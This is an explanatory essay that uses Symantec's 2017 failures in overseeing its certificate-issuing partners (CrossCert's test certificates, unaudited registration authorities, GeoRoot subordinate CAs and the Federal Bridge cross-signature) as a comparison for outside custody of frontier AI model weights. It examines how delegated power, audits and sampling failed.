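# Symantec's certificate-issuing partners as a comparison for outside access to AI model weights

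## What do website certificates and model weights have in common?

Symantec, an American security company, was one of the largest issuers of website certificates until 2017. These are the files that let a browser confirm it has reached the right site. The Google Chrome team wrote in March 2017 that Symantec's certificates had made up more than 30 percent of all valid ones in January 2015. Symantec let outside companies issue some certificates under its name and relied mainly on audits to check them. Browser makers found that oversight inadequate and, because of this and other failures, withdrew trust from Symantec's certificates in 2017 and 2018.

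Developers of the most capable AI models now have outside partners too. Cloud providers, deployment partners and government bodies may run or hold a developer's model weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). The developer has to decide how far to rely on these partners and how to check what they do.

### What a certificate does

Someone who opens a bank's website needs a connection that nobody along the way can read and that really leads to the bank's computer. Encryption prevents eavesdropping, but that does little good if the computer at the other end belongs to a thief.

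Certificates help protect a website's visitors from thieves. The site's owner generates a pair of keys, which are long numbers, publishes one and keeps the other private. Only the private key can decrypt what the public key has encrypted, and anyone with the public key can verify a signature made with the private one. A certificate ties the public key to the site's domain name, much as a passport ties a photograph to a name (a comparison from Certificate Transparency, a project that engineers at Google began). A certificate authority (CA) then signs the certificate. A CA is an organisation whose signature makes browsers accept that a website is what it claims to be. When a browser connects, the server sends the certificate, the browser checks the signature, and the two use the public key to agree on how to encrypt the session.

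Any CA can issue a certificate for any website, including one it has no dealings with, and this is the system's weak point. In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch CA, and used its systems to issue a certificate covering Google's subdomains. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the report of an investigation for the Dutch interior ministry, reconstructs the attack that followed. To exploit a false certificate, an attacker must get between the users and the real site. This attacker probably did so by feeding false entries to the servers that translate site names into network addresses. People who asked for a Google site then arrived at an imitation, and their browsers accepted its certificate because a recognised CA had signed it. The attacker could collect their passwords and read what they sent.

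The attack reached about 300,000 users, almost all of them in Iran. The investigators counted network addresses and call the figure a very rough approximation. Google had done nothing wrong. In *Forged Google Certificate*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2011) blamed the design of the certificate system, which he said had "too many single points of trust."

### From the root to the site

A browser comes with a list of root certificates, each belonging to a CA that the browser's maker has decided to accept. This list is much shorter than a list of every key that may sign a website's certificate. The private keys behind the roots are so valuable that CAs lock them in vault-like facilities and rarely use them. Let's Encrypt, a CA that issues free certificates, keeps its root offline. The root key signs certificates for a second layer of keys, called intermediates, which sign the certificates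 of ordinary websites day to day.

The server sends the browser the site's own certificate and the certificate of the intermediate that signed it. The browser checks each signature in this chain in turn until it reaches a root on its list. It then accepts the site, or warns the user if it can't reach such a root.

The intermediate and the root can belong to different companies. A large CA can sign a certificate for another organisation's key, which makes that organisation a subordinate CA that signs certificates with its own key. Browsers will then accept those certificates as readily as the large CA's.

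### Checking and signing

Issuing a certificate involves checking the request and signing the certificate, and different organisations can do these two jobs. The checker must at least establish that the applicant controls the domain. In a typical method described by the Certificate Transparency project, the CA asks the applicant to publish a random value in the domain's address records, which only someone in control of the domain can do. If the certificate will also carry a company's name, the checker must confirm that the company exists and made the request. Signing means applying the private key to the finished document, which a computer does in an instant.

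An outsider can do the checking without having access to the key. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, the industry's rulebook, calls such an outsider a registration authority (RA) and specifies that it "is not a CA, and hence does not sign or issue Certificates". The rulebook's broader term, Delegated Third Party, covers any outsider that performs part of a CA's duties and whose work falls outside the CA's own audits.

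On paper, this leaves the power to issue certificates with the CA. But if the CA's computers sign whatever the RA approves, the RA can in effect issue certificates itself, and protecting the CA's key does little to limit that power. Some of Symantec's partners were RAs with this kind of power.

The DigiNotar intruder broke in and exploited the same gap. DigiNotar kept its signing keys in a hardware security module, a device built to guard them. The intruder took over the servers that sent requests to the module and could then produce false certificates whenever a key was active. Hoogstraaten and colleagues listed 531 of them and warned that the list was incomplete.

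Since August 2017 the rulebook has kept the check on domain control for the CA itself. Outsiders may still do other identity checks.

### Rules, audits, lists and logs

The rulebook, formally called the Baseline Requirements, sets the minimum rules for publicly trusted certificates. CAs and browser makers agree on these rules in the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body that adopted the first version in 2011 and released the latest amendment on 2 December 2026. The rules bind CAs only because browser makers enforce them. Issuing a certificate that breaks them is called misissuance, even if no one is harmed.

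A WebTrust audit is an accountant's report on whether a CA or RA met set criteria. CPA Canada, the Canadian accountants' body, manages the scheme and enrols the firms that may do the audits, as its *Overview of WebTrust services* explains. A report that lists failures is called "qualified". Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, acknowledges in its 2026 announcement *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* that audit reports generally show little of the particular controls and tests behind the auditor's conclusion.

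Each major browser or operating-system maker runs a root program to decide which CAs its software trusts. Google Chrome's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) requires a full audit every year and holds each CA responsible for its subordinate CAs and Delegated Third Parties. The most severe penalty is distrust, which means the software will stop accepting a CA's certificates.

Certificate Transparency is a system of public, searchable, append-only logs of issued certificates. Its founders created it because audits miss things, and a wrongly issued certificate could go unnoticed for a long time. The logs show which certificate authority issued a certificate, when, and for which domain, but not who checked the request.

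### What model weights are

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is mostly a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The developer's computers set the weights by adjusting them repeatedly during training. The weights of a frontier model, one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time, fill terabytes of storage, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND.

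The same study explains why a thief would want the weights. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimates that running a model costs less than half a cent for about 750 words. Although these prices date from the models of 2023, they show how much a thief could save, since someone with a copy of the weights pays to run the model but not to train it. The holder also needs computing power and the model's architecture, the plan by which the numbers fit together, though RAND thought a skilled holder might infer the architecture from the weights. The holder can then run the model without restrictions or monitoring.

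The developer also cannot get copied weights back. A false certificate works only while browsers accept it, so browser makers can disable it by changing their software. Copied weights work without anyone's acceptance, and the holder can duplicate them, send them abroad and alter them without using the developer's machines.

The refusals that a developer trains into a model give little protection here. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a study of models with published weights, notes that users can get round built-in safeguards with a little further training or cleverly worded requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the safeguards as relatively easy to remove and the spread of released weights as irreversible. Both papers discuss deliberate publication, but a leaked copy is no easier to retrieve. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one, and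 arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the best of their time.

### Custody and query access

Most people who use a frontier model have only query access, which means they can send it inputs and read its outputs, usually through a chat window or an API (an interface for other software), while the weights stay on someone else's server. Someone has custody of the weights if the weight files are on machines they control.

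Query access is easier to revoke than a copy of the weights. If a relationship goes wrong, whoever runs the model can close a user's account the same day, leaving the user with only old outputs. A developer that falls out with a custodian can demand that the custodian delete the file, but must then take the custodian's word or find a way to check. A user with query access may still misuse the model before anyone notices, but someone else is in a position to notice and stop it.

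Researchers have their own terms for related distinctions, and these need careful reading. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses "black-box access" for something close to query access, in which an evaluator sees outputs but cannot inspect the weights or the model's intermediate computations. "Grey-box" has at least two meanings. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses it for a limited view of the model's internals. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for the position of a business that deploys another company's model and has the logs, the standing instructions and the records of what the model did, but not the weights. Such a business has only query access, but it can shape what the model does for thousands of people and may keep the main record of it.

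"White-box" access isn't quite custody either. An evaluator could study every internal computation on the developer's own machines and leave without a file.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts model weights, which a developer can gather on secured servers, with research know-how, which is scattered through code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Custody of weights is therefore definite, because a developer could in principle list everywhere its weights are stored, but nobody could make such a list for the know-how.

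Developers describe how they intend to protect weights in a safety framework, a published policy on the safeguards and security that their most capable models must have. Frameworks usually require stricter measures for models capable of more damage. Anthropic published one in September 2023 and OpenAI published a first version that December, both voluntarily. Since 1 January 2026, California has required large developers to write a framework, publish it, comply with it and review it every year, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). A summary in the National Law Review adds that the framework must cover how the developer secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer, including transfers by insiders.

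### The problem they share

In both settings, people trust one organisation, other organisations act with its power, and outsiders cannot easily see which of them acted. A browser accepted a Symantec certificate because the chain ended at a Symantec root, regardless of which company had reviewed the request. Someone who relies on an AI model, or is harmed by its misuse, may know the developer's name and may even have read its safety framework, but cannot see whose machines hold the weights or who there could copy them.

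Outside investigators do not start out much better placed. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* gives an external regulator or response team arriving after an incident as its typical example of an investigator with black-box access. Such a team can see only inputs, outputs and visible behaviour, and needs the cooperation of whoever holds the model to learn more. Even cooperation may not be enough. DigiNotar itself asked to be investigated, but it had generally stored its logs on the servers that the intruder controlled, and the investigators found signs of tampering, so the absence of suspicious entries in a log proved nothing.

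The similarity so far is structural. It does not show that partners who hold weights will fail as Symantec's partners did, or that the browser makers' remedies would suit AI. An RA makes many small judgments, and each approval produces a signed document that others can inspect. A company with custody of weights mostly has to keep a file from getting out, and if it fails, the public may have nothing to inspect. These differences might make the Symantec record more worrying for AI developers, or irrelevant to them. Which is true depends on what Symantec handed over, why its checks failed, and whether AI developers' partners are in a comparable position.

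## What powers did Symantec give to outsiders?

Some of Symantec's partners could only sell its certificates, while others could sign certificates with their own keys. Most of the public record of these arrangements comes from Symantec. In early 2017, Mozilla and others publicly questioned the company, and it posted its answers in Mozilla's bug tracker under bug 1334377. In its 12 February response, Symantec (2017) described four grades of partner.

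| Partner | Who held the signing key | Who checked identity | Who made the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subordinate CA (Google, Apple) | The partner, on its own premises | The partner | The partner |
| RA (CrossCert and three others) | Symantec | The RA | The RA |
| Processing agent (Xolphin) | Symantec | The agent gathered company documents; Symantec reviewed them and checked the domain | Symantec |
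| Reseller | Symantec | Symantec | Symantec |

RAs and processing agents both lacked a signing key, but only an RA's approval was enough to get a certificate issued. A processing agent collected proof, in the local language, that a company existed, and telephoned to confirm that the person ordering the certificate had the authority to order it. Symantec's staff then decided whether to approve the order. In a later response, Symantec added that agents could not start any check of who controlled a domain. They could only send links to domain registration records, which Symantec's staff would verify or ignore.

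An RA faced no such review. Symantec's *Issue T*, a statement to Mozilla's security mailing list, describes the programme as authorising trained partner staff "to complete all steps for authentication, review, and certificate issuance."

### The four RAs

In 2017, four RAs could still approve website certificates: CrossCert in South Korea and three Latin American companies, Certisign, Certsuperior and Certisur. Symantec inherited these relationships when it bought VeriSign's certificate business in 2010.

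Symantec said it used RAs because they knew the local language and business requirements and had a physical presence in the country. The need for language skills, at least, was real, since Symantec had to recruit Korean speakers when it took over CrossCert's work in January 2017, and the pace of its rechecking depended on finding them. The RAs were also resellers that paid Symantec for the certificates they sold, so they had a commercial interest in the orders they checked, as Symantec did in the orders it checked itself.

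In April 2017 Symantec counted 31,489 active certificates that relied on checks by the four companies. Certisign accounted for 13,521 of them and CrossCert for 10,603. Symantec also named ten earlier RAs whose power to approve website certificates it had ended between 2011 and 2014, as the Baseline Requirements took effect. It had no audits for any of them.

Some certificates still depended on an RA's checks years after the RA made them. An RA could check a company and its domains once and set up an account from which the company ordered certificates for those domains. The rules let a CA reuse such a check for 39 months, and a certificate issued near the end of that period could last for years. NamITech stopped acting as an RA in November 2012, yet 167 certificates based on its checks were still active in April 2017.

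### One order through CrossCert

In the second half of 2016, CrossCert began offering its customers trial certificates so they could check whether browsers and devices recognised the root before buying more. CrossCert put "test" in place of the customer's organisation name, which made the trial certificates easy to find later for revocation. Orders for trial certificates went through the same steps as any other order.

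The request first went into Symantec's system, where software compared its contents with a list of risk words. Symantec's examples included "test", famous brands, and strings common in the names of scam sites. A match flagged the order, and CrossCert could not issue the certificate until somebody cleared the flag.

CrossCert's own staff could override a flag. Symantec's administrators granted this privilege to RA staff who had passed an annual exam, and a guide explained what each flag meant. Symantec did not have to approve overrides and did not review the override logs afterwards. For the trial certificates, CrossCert's managers authorised the overrides and its staff carried them out. According to Symantec's 26 January disclosure (Symantec, 2017), CrossCert did not consult Symantec about the flags or the new service.

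Allowing overrides was sensible, because a filter that looks for "test" will also stop www.flatestimate.com (Symantec's example), and a person has to let such orders through. Symantec set the filter to be cautious and found that most flags were false alarms. But this made clearing flags routine work for an RA, and an improper override looked much like a proper one.

The filter also could not detect whether anyone had checked the applicant. Three of CrossCert's internal test certificates contained the word "example", but the filter did not flag them because that word was not on its list. CrossCert issued them without completing the checks.

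Once CrossCert had approved an order, Symantec's software ran a technical check that no RA could override. It confirmed, among other things, that the key was long enough, that the certificate would not last longer than 39 months and that the signature would use an accepted method. (Symantec's early answers call the flags that CrossCert cleared "compliance failure flags", which makes it sound as if CrossCert could bypass this check too. Symantec later said that RAs could clear only the risk-word flags.)

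If the order passed, Symantec's system generated a serial number and signed the certificate with a Symantec key. The next day the software ran the same technical checks on it again. A certificate in the correct format with a made-up organisation name would pass both times. Before the certificate was signed, only CrossCert's staff could establish that the applicant was genuine.

### Why the certificates did not identify CrossCert

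The finished certificate carried a Symantec signature but did not show who had approved it. CrossCert had no subordinate CA of its own, so Symantec had authorised it to issue from five shared ones, which bore the Symantec, VeriSign, GeoTrust and Thawte brands. Asked whether a program could reliably identify CrossCert's certificates from their contents, Symantec answered "No." Searching for the country code KR would not reliably find them, because Symantec also handled some Korean orders itself.

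CrossCert's published rules allowed only the country code KR, for South Korea, in its website certificates. At least one outside observer had assumed that Symantec's system enforced this limit, until he noticed certificates marked BD, for Bangladesh. Symantec confirmed that CrossCert had used other country codes. Symantec's list of certificate fields shows how this could happen. The RA filled in the organisation, town, region and country, and the software screened all of these except the country for risk words.

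Using shared CAs did not break any rules. Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues*, the browser maker's list of confirmed problems, says that unmarked issuance by RAs did not in itself violate any existing policy. But Symantec gave each RA that handled other kinds of certificates, such as those for email, its own subordinate CAs. If it had done the same for website certificates, anyone could have used the public logs to list the certificates CrossCert issued.

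### Extended validation

CAs also sell extended-validation (EV) certificates, for which they must investigate the applicant company more thoroughly. EV issuance has its own audit, and none of the four RAs had passed one. Symantec generally handled EV orders itself, with the RAs acting only as resellers.

This was a practice, not a technical limit. The shared CAs that the RAs used led up to roots that browsers accepted for EV, and in answers dated 15 May, Symantec (2017) acknowledged that the RAs could technically cause EV certificates to be issued. Three of them did so between January 2014 and February 2015. Certsuperior's checks led to 3 certificates and Certisur's to 24, and Symantec said it later confirmed that these checks met the EV guidelines. CrossCert issued one EV certificate to help diagnose a customer's connection problem, and that certificate did not meet the guidelines.

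These are small numbers, and nobody reported any harm. Mozilla objected that Symantec had made it possible for companies without the audits to issue EV certificates, had found out about this before 2017, and apparently still did not block it. Mozilla also complained that Symantec had not reported the certificates as misissuances at the time.

### GeoRoot: partners with their own keys

Under its GeoRoot programme, Symantec went further and signed certificates for CAs that large customers ran independently on their own premises. Symantec's *Issue V*, another of its statements to the mailing list, names five such customers: Intel, the American health insurer Aetna, the Italian bank UniCredit, Google and Apple. The certificates these customers issued never passed through Symantec's system, so its risk-word filter and final technical check did not apply to them.

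The five used this power differently. Google and Apple ran active, audited CAs. Intel's was dormant except once a quarter, when Intel took it out of storage to sign a list of revoked certificates. Mozilla had privately agreed that such a CA needed no audit. Aetna and UniCredit both issued certificates, and Symantec struggled to get acceptable audits from either.

UniCredit's case shows how much harder it was to control a partner that had a key. In *UniCredit Subordinate External issuing certificates without subject alternative name extension*, a 2016 report on Mozilla's bug tracker, keeler listed four of the bank's certificates that lacked the compulsory field for the domain names a certificate covers. UniCredit's published practices, last updated in 2012, treated the field as optional. The bank revoked the certificates and reported that it had put controls in place. Then keeler found two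 more with the same fault, both issued in June. Google asked UniCredit about its audits and learned that the bank had none and had not known it needed any until after a disclosure deadline had passed.

Symantec told UniCredit to stop issuing certificates by 30 September 2016. To limit disruption to the bank, Symantec let it keep the CA running until 30 November, solely to tell browsers which existing certificates were still valid. On 3 October UniCredit issued another certificate. The bank called this a misunderstanding and revoked the certificate, but Google announced that it would block the bank's CA in Chrome, and Symantec revoked the CA on 18 October.

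Mozilla argued that Symantec should have revoked the CA as soon as it withdrew the right to issue, unless it took over publishing which certificates were valid. Symantec could not take this over because, as it explained, UniCredit operated the CA and Symantec had no access to its private key. For the same reason, the September instruction depended entirely on UniCredit's cooperation. With CrossCert, by contrast, Symantec switched off all issuing rights on the day it learned of the problem.

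UniCredit still had a working key after its CA certificate was revoked. In *add revoked UniCredit intermediates to OneCRL*, keeler asked Mozilla to put the revoked CA on Firefox's blocklist. Someone replied that another CA, Actalis, had already signed a new certificate for the same UniCredit CA, with a technical restriction on the domains it could cover. The restriction made this arrangement much safer than Symantec's, but some participants doubted whether a CA that had lost its certificate for breaking the rules should get another one so easily.

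Having its own key could also protect a partner from Symantec's failures. When Chrome later withdrew trust from Symantec, the browser's open-source project, Chromium, exempted independent subordinate CAs that had current audits and whose keys Symantec had never controlled.

### The US Federal Bridge

The US government runs its own certificate system, the Federal PKI (public key infrastructure), for purposes such as identifying staff and signing documents. The government had applied to join Mozilla's list of roots, but Mozilla thought the application was unlikely to succeed because bringing the whole system into line with its policies would be so difficult. Federal PKI certificates worked in Firefox anyway because of a signature by VeriSign.

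The signature was a cross-signature, in which one CA vouches for the key of another CA that already belongs to a different system. A CA called the Federal Bridge is at the centre of the Federal PKI and exchanges cross-signatures with member organisations so that each can accept the others' certificates. VeriSign first cross-signed the system in 2009, and Symantec continued the arrangement after it bought the business. A browser could therefore start at a VeriSign root, go through a VeriSign intermediate to the Federal Bridge, and from there reach any CA the Bridge had signed. The government wrote policy codes into its certificates to limit what they could be used for, but browsers did not process those codes when they followed the chain.

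*Intermediate certificate disclosure deadline in 2 weeks* (Stradling, 2016) reminded CAs to declare every intermediate certificate that browsers would accept. In the mailing-list discussion that followed, Kenneth Myers, a contractor who supported the Federal PKI, wrote that the system comprised 254 CAs and more than 22 million active certificates. As far as Mozilla could tell, Symantec's cross-signature made all of the system's certificates publicly trusted. Some of its CAs had not had the kind of audit Mozilla required.

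Myers defended the arrangement on the grounds that members of the Federal PKI had to pass audits against the government's own standards. He added that revoking Symantec's signature might stop federal agencies from accepting certificates that Symantec's customers relied on. Eric Mill, another participant, replied that agencies accepted those certificates because the Federal Bridge had signed Symantec's CA, and that Symantec could withdraw its own signature without affecting that. Mill was technically right, but Myers answered that the membership agreement required each side to sign the other, so removing one signature meant removing both.

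Another CA, IdenTrust, had also cross-signed the Federal Bridge. It revoked its signature in February 2016, about a week after Mozilla raised the issue. Symantec let its own signature expire that July. Mozilla later asked whether Symantec had known that its signature made the whole Federal PKI trusted in browsers, and offered three possible answers. Symantec chose none of them and replied that it had been working with the government since 2014 to find out whether the signature was necessary. Symantec was also asked whether federal issuers could have produced EV certificates in its name. It said it could not answer definitively because it supported only part of the system.

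In 2017 Mozilla concluded that the CAs beneath two Symantec intermediates, which served government contractors and agencies, could issue website certificates without the audit required for them. Symantec replied that it ran these CAs on its own systems, which blocked website certificates for every customer but one. That customer, a government contractor, had issued 33 certificates for servers that controlled network logins. Symantec had thought the audit unnecessary because of its controls and the CAs' intended use. Mozilla rejected this reasoning because its policy was "based on capability, not intent", and Symantec arranged to cut the intermediates off from the public roots on 24 May 2017.

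## How did the bad certificates come to light, and why had the checks missed them?

On 19 January 2017 Andrew Ayer, an independent researcher, published a list of roughly 270 suspicious certificates, from several CAs, that he had found in the Certificate Transparency logs. They had the word "test" or "example" in the fields that identify a certificate's owner. Symantec traced 127 to its own systems and found that CrossCert, its South Korean RA, had issued every one.

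Anyone could have run this search, and the rival CA DigiCert soon ran a similar one. Rowley (2017), in *Test Certificates*, circulated a long list of DigiCert's findings, then told readers the same day to ignore all but the certificates from Verizon, the American telecoms company. Many of the others were legitimate because the rules allow a certificate to carry the label "For testing purpose only", so somebody still has to check each certificate that a search for "test" finds.

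Only 31 of CrossCert's 127 certificates still worked when Ayer published his list. Symantec revoked them the next morning.

### The 127 certificates

In its disclosure of 26 January, Symantec (2017) sorted the certificates into six categories.

| Category | Number | Date of issue | Contents | Purpose, according to CrossCert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 14 July 2016 | Domains such as example.com and test1.com | Its own testing |
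| B | 6 | October to December 2016 | "test" in the domain name | Its own testing |
| C | 21 | January 2010 to May 2012 | "test" as the organisation | Customers' testing |
| D | 93 | 21 October 2016 to 18 January 2017 | "test" as the organisation | Customers' testing |
| E | 2 | 24 October 2016 | "test" as the organisation, "crosscert" in the domain name | Its own testing |
| F | 1 | 28 October 2016 | "test" as the organisation, an unregistered domain | Customers' testing |

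CrossCert said that all of this was testing. Its managers had approved the recent overrides, and most of the recent certificates belonged to its trial service. The 21 old certificates show that the practice began before that service existed.

If CrossCert had checked who controlled each domain, most of these certificates would have been fairly harmless, because each customer would have held a certificate for its own site with a nonsensical organisation name on it. CrossCert told Symantec that it had done its checks properly. But the one certificate in category F was for dev119money.com, an unregistered domain. The registered domain was 119money.com, and someone had left out the dot after "dev". A working check would have stopped the order, because no applicant can prove control of a domain that doesn't exist. Mozilla also found that CrossCert had issued certificates for domains that belonged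 to neither CrossCert nor Symantec, without completing the checks.

### From 127 to "at least 30,000"

Symantec then asked CrossCert for the paperwork behind its other certificates and found incomplete records of the telephone calls CrossCert was supposed to make to confirm orders. CrossCert may have made some of those calls, but nobody could tell which. Symantec decided it could not rely on any of CrossCert's past checks.

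On 12 February Symantec announced that it would close the RA programme and recheck every active certificate from all four RAs. It said there were about 11,600 from CrossCert and 20,000 from the other three companies.

The figure that made the case famous comes from these certificates. On 23 March, Google announced its plan to withdraw trust from Symantec's certificates and wrote that the number known to be misissued had grown from 127 to "at least 30,000". Google did not explain in the announcement where the larger number came from. One reader asked what was wrong with the 30,000 certificates, and another accused Google of inflating the number. Boing Boing (2017) carried a report that Symantec's CAs had "improperly issued more than 30,000 certificates" and that such certificates let their holders impersonate the affected sites.

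Symantec replied the next day in a statement that called Google's claims "exaggerated and misleading". It insisted that 127 certificates had been misissued and that they had caused "no consumer harm". The blog post *Symantec deserves a certificate for shouting about Google* reproduces the statement and mocks it.

Some people with no stake in Symantec also thought Google had blurred the important distinction between certificates that were misissued and those that only might have been. Tune The Web's *Thoughts on Google versus Symantec*, by a web developer whose own site used a certificate from a Symantec-owned brand, complained that Google had left out the word "potentially". Google was in effect treating a certificate as misissued if its paperwork was missing, even when the right person held it.

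Florian Weimer posted *Google distrusts Symantec for mis-issuing 30,000 HTTPS certs* (2017) to a cryptography mailing list two days after Google's announcement. He separated certificates that a domain's owner had never requested from certificates with nonsense in their descriptive fields, such as "12" for the organisation. He guessed that most of the 30,000 were neither, and that a proper process would probably have produced the same certificates as the broken one. These would look no different from properly issued certificates, so outsiders could not use the logs to find them.

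Google had an argument for its wording, since any breach of the rules counts as misissuance and the rules require a CA to keep records of its checks. That argument covers many of CrossCert's certificates. It is much weaker for the other 20,000, which came from the three Latin American RAs, because in March 2017 nobody had shown that those RAs had skipped any checks. Their poor audits gave reason to doubt their work but didn't show that the certificates were bad. The 30,000 were the certificates whose checks people could no longer rely on.

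Symantec's number was too low because it included only the certificates Ayer had found by searching for two words. In April, Symantec published the first results of its own review, which covered certificates that were still active.

| RA | Active certificates | Reviewed so far | With errors | Share of reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrossCert | 10,603 | 8,459 | 200 | 2.4% |
| Certsuperior | 4,430 | 4,316 | 228 | 5.3% |
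| Certisign | 13,521 | 8,685 | 34 | 0.4% |
| Certisur | 2,935 | 1,550 | 12 | 0.8% |
| Total | 31,489 | 23,010 | 474 | 2.1% |

The errors included misspelled organisation names, missing documents, and addresses that used an imprecise name for Mexico City, which had recently changed its official name. Symantec revoked these certificates within 24 hours. It did not report finding any certificate held by an impostor.

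How reassuring this is depends on how Symantec did the review. It checked CrossCert's certificates from scratch, as if each were a new order. For the other three RAs, it began with software that visited the website named in each certificate and checked whether the certificate was installed there. This is a reasonable test, since a thief's certificate would probably not be on the real site. But Symantec also relied on the RAs' own records, which Mozilla pointed out were suspect given the state of the RAs' audits.

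Google complained that Symantec had created a significant risk for Chrome's users, but neither Google nor Mozilla reported an attack that used any of these certificates.

The Baseline Requirements oblige a CA to revoke a certificate when it learns that the certificate broke the rules. Some critics wanted Symantec to revoke all of the RAs' certificates at once. Symantec refused, arguing that mass revocation would disrupt thousands of sites and that a CA should reserve it for clear security risks. It preferred to recheck the certificates first and revoke those it found faulty.

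### The checks Symantec did itself

People on Mozilla's mailing list repeatedly asked Symantec what it had done, apart from reading audit reports, to check whether its RAs were following the rules. Symantec pointed to its training, written procedures and software, none of which could show whether an RA had really checked an applicant. To find failures in the RAs' identity checks, Symantec "relied on their independent WebTrust audits".

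Symantec never sampled the work of its registration authorities (RAs) because the rules did not require it. A certificate authority had to review 3 percent of its certificates every quarter, but it could leave out an RA's certificates if the RA had its own annual WebTrust audit.

This exemption probably mattered a great deal. CrossCert issued the 93 trial certificates in category D in about three months, and a reviewer who looked at any of them would have seen that the organisation was called "test". If Symantec had reviewed a random 3 percent of CrossCert's certificates from those months, the chance of missing all 93 would have been about 6 percent (0.97^93).

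Symantec also had logs of CrossCert's overrides. Asked whether it reviewed such logs regularly, occasionally or at all, Symantec answered "No."

Most flags were false alarms, so reading every entry would have been tedious, but the trial certificates formed an obvious pattern. One RA had cleared the same word in the same field dozens of times in three months. A monthly count of overrides by company and by word would probably have revealed it. Symantec later agreed that this kind of analysis would help and said it would start producing such reports.

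Symantec recorded its certificates in public logs and had even built a monitoring tool so that customers could look for suspicious certificates in their own names. It could also have found CrossCert's bad certificates in those logs, but it learned about them from Ayer.

### CrossCert's audit

The only remaining check was the audit, and the South Korean office of the accounting firm Ernst & Young had given CrossCert a clean report for the year to 30 June 2016.

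The report listed only three of the five Symantec CAs from which CrossCert could issue certificates. Symantec had not noticed the omission. Someone on the mailing list found it by comparing the published report with Ayer's findings, in which 15 of the test certificates came from two CAs that the report did not list.

Ernst & Young first explained the omission by saying that CrossCert had not disclosed all the CAs. It later said that CrossCert had disclosed them but, for budget reasons, had reduced the number that auditors could sample. If the later account is correct, the auditors knew about the gap and issued a clean report without mentioning it. In either case, CrossCert had helped decide what its own auditors would examine, while Symantec, which depended on the result, had not supplied the list of CAs.

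The auditors examined 25 of the certificates that remained in scope. According to Symantec, the auditor chooses the sample size based on factors such as the company's history and how much of its work is automated.

A sample of 25 certificates can easily miss a rare fault. Suppose an RA has issued 10,000 certificates in a year and 127 of them are bad. (These numbers are illustrative, not CrossCert's actual output for a year.) A certificate picked at random is good with probability 0.9873, so the chance that all 25 in a sample are good is 0.9873 to the power of 25, or about 0.73. The auditors would therefore find at least one bad certificate only about 27 percent of the time. To have a 95 percent chance of finding one, they would need a sample of about 235.

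In the real case, a bigger sample would not have helped, because CrossCert issued none of the 127 certificates during the audited year, July 2015 to June 2016. It had issued 21 before June 2012 and the other 106 after June 2016. The next annual audit would have covered the 106, but its period did not end until June 2017, and Ayer found them in January 2017.

This excuses the auditors for missing the test certificates, but not for missing the poor records, which were much more common. A small sample usually catches a common fault. If one file in ten had gaps, a sample of 25 would include at least one such file about 93 percent of the time. Symantec examined some samples of CrossCert's work in early 2017 and soon concluded that CrossCert's record keeping was materially deficient. Symantec then stopped accepting audits from Ernst & Young's Korean office.

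CrossCert's earlier audits were no better as a safeguard, because through 2015 it had only the general WebTrust audit for CAs, which does not test whether a company follows the Baseline Requirements.

### The other three RAs

Certsuperior, in Mexico, had the worst report. For several years its auditor was SmartIT, which had no licence to carry out WebTrust audits in Mexico. Symantec discovered this in 2016 and made Certsuperior hire Deloitte, another large accounting firm, which issued a qualified report.

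The annex to that report, *Follow-up of Identified Gaps*, lists the failures. The practice statement on Certsuperior's website, which is supposed to tell the public how the company checks applicants, was illegible. The company had no plan for training staff in the basics of certificates, the checking procedures or fraudsters' tricks. People without a trusted role could access requests awaiting validation. No firewall separated the computers used for approving certificates from the rest of the office network. Certsuperior had scanned only its public website for security holes, and the people who ran the scans lacked both technical skill and independence.

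Symantec gave Certsuperior 90 days to fix the problems. Deloitte then audited Certsuperior again, and the annex marks every item "Remedied". But this second audit examined Certsuperior's controls on a single date, so it could not show whether the certificates issued during the year covered by the failed audit were sound. Symantec did not check those certificates. When Mozilla's community asked why, Symantec answered that the rules did not require it to. Symantec had also not told Mozilla about the failed audit.

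The later review suggests that this was a mistake. Certsuperior, the RA with the most alarming audit, also had by far the highest error rate of the four. Some of the errors came from the change in Mexico City's name, which would have affected a Mexican company most, so the rate may exaggerate how bad Certsuperior's work was. Even so, Symantec could have found the faulty certificates months earlier.

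Certisur, in contrast, had clean reports from a licensed auditor, but they were all for the general WebTrust audit. Auditors had been required to test companies against the Baseline Requirements for periods starting in 2013 or later, and Certisur had never had that test. Symantec's compliance staff did not notice until 2016. They then asked for the right audit the next time, and Certisur went on issuing certificates in the meantime.

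Certisign had the right kind of audit, but the letters reporting it were defective. One letter from Ernst & Young's Brazilian office gave the audit period as 2014 in its introduction but as 2014 and 2015 in its conclusion. Symantec had to ask several times before it got a correction. The corrected letter, for 2015, showed that the auditors had used an outdated version of the criteria. Symantec also could not find Certisign's 2012 audit, and by April 2017 the 2016 audit was overdue.

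Mozilla wrote that Certisign's audits appeared to be in order apart from the late report. Certisign also had the lowest error rate in Symantec's review. The muddled letter suggests carelessness, but it may have been mostly the auditor's.

Both Certisign and CrossCert were still using practice statements dated 2012, although the rules call for an update every year. Symantec answered that each statement contained a clause giving priority to the current Baseline Requirements. That clause may have kept the documents legally up to date, but an employee in 2016 would have learned little from it about how to check an applicant.

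### Why the browser makers did not see the warnings

KPMG audited Symantec itself, and browser makers received KPMG's reports. A failed audit at an RA did not appear in those reports because KPMG's opinion did not cover the results of the partners' audits. Symantec explained in May 2017 that KPMG looked only at whether Symantec had asked for the audits and followed up on any gaps.

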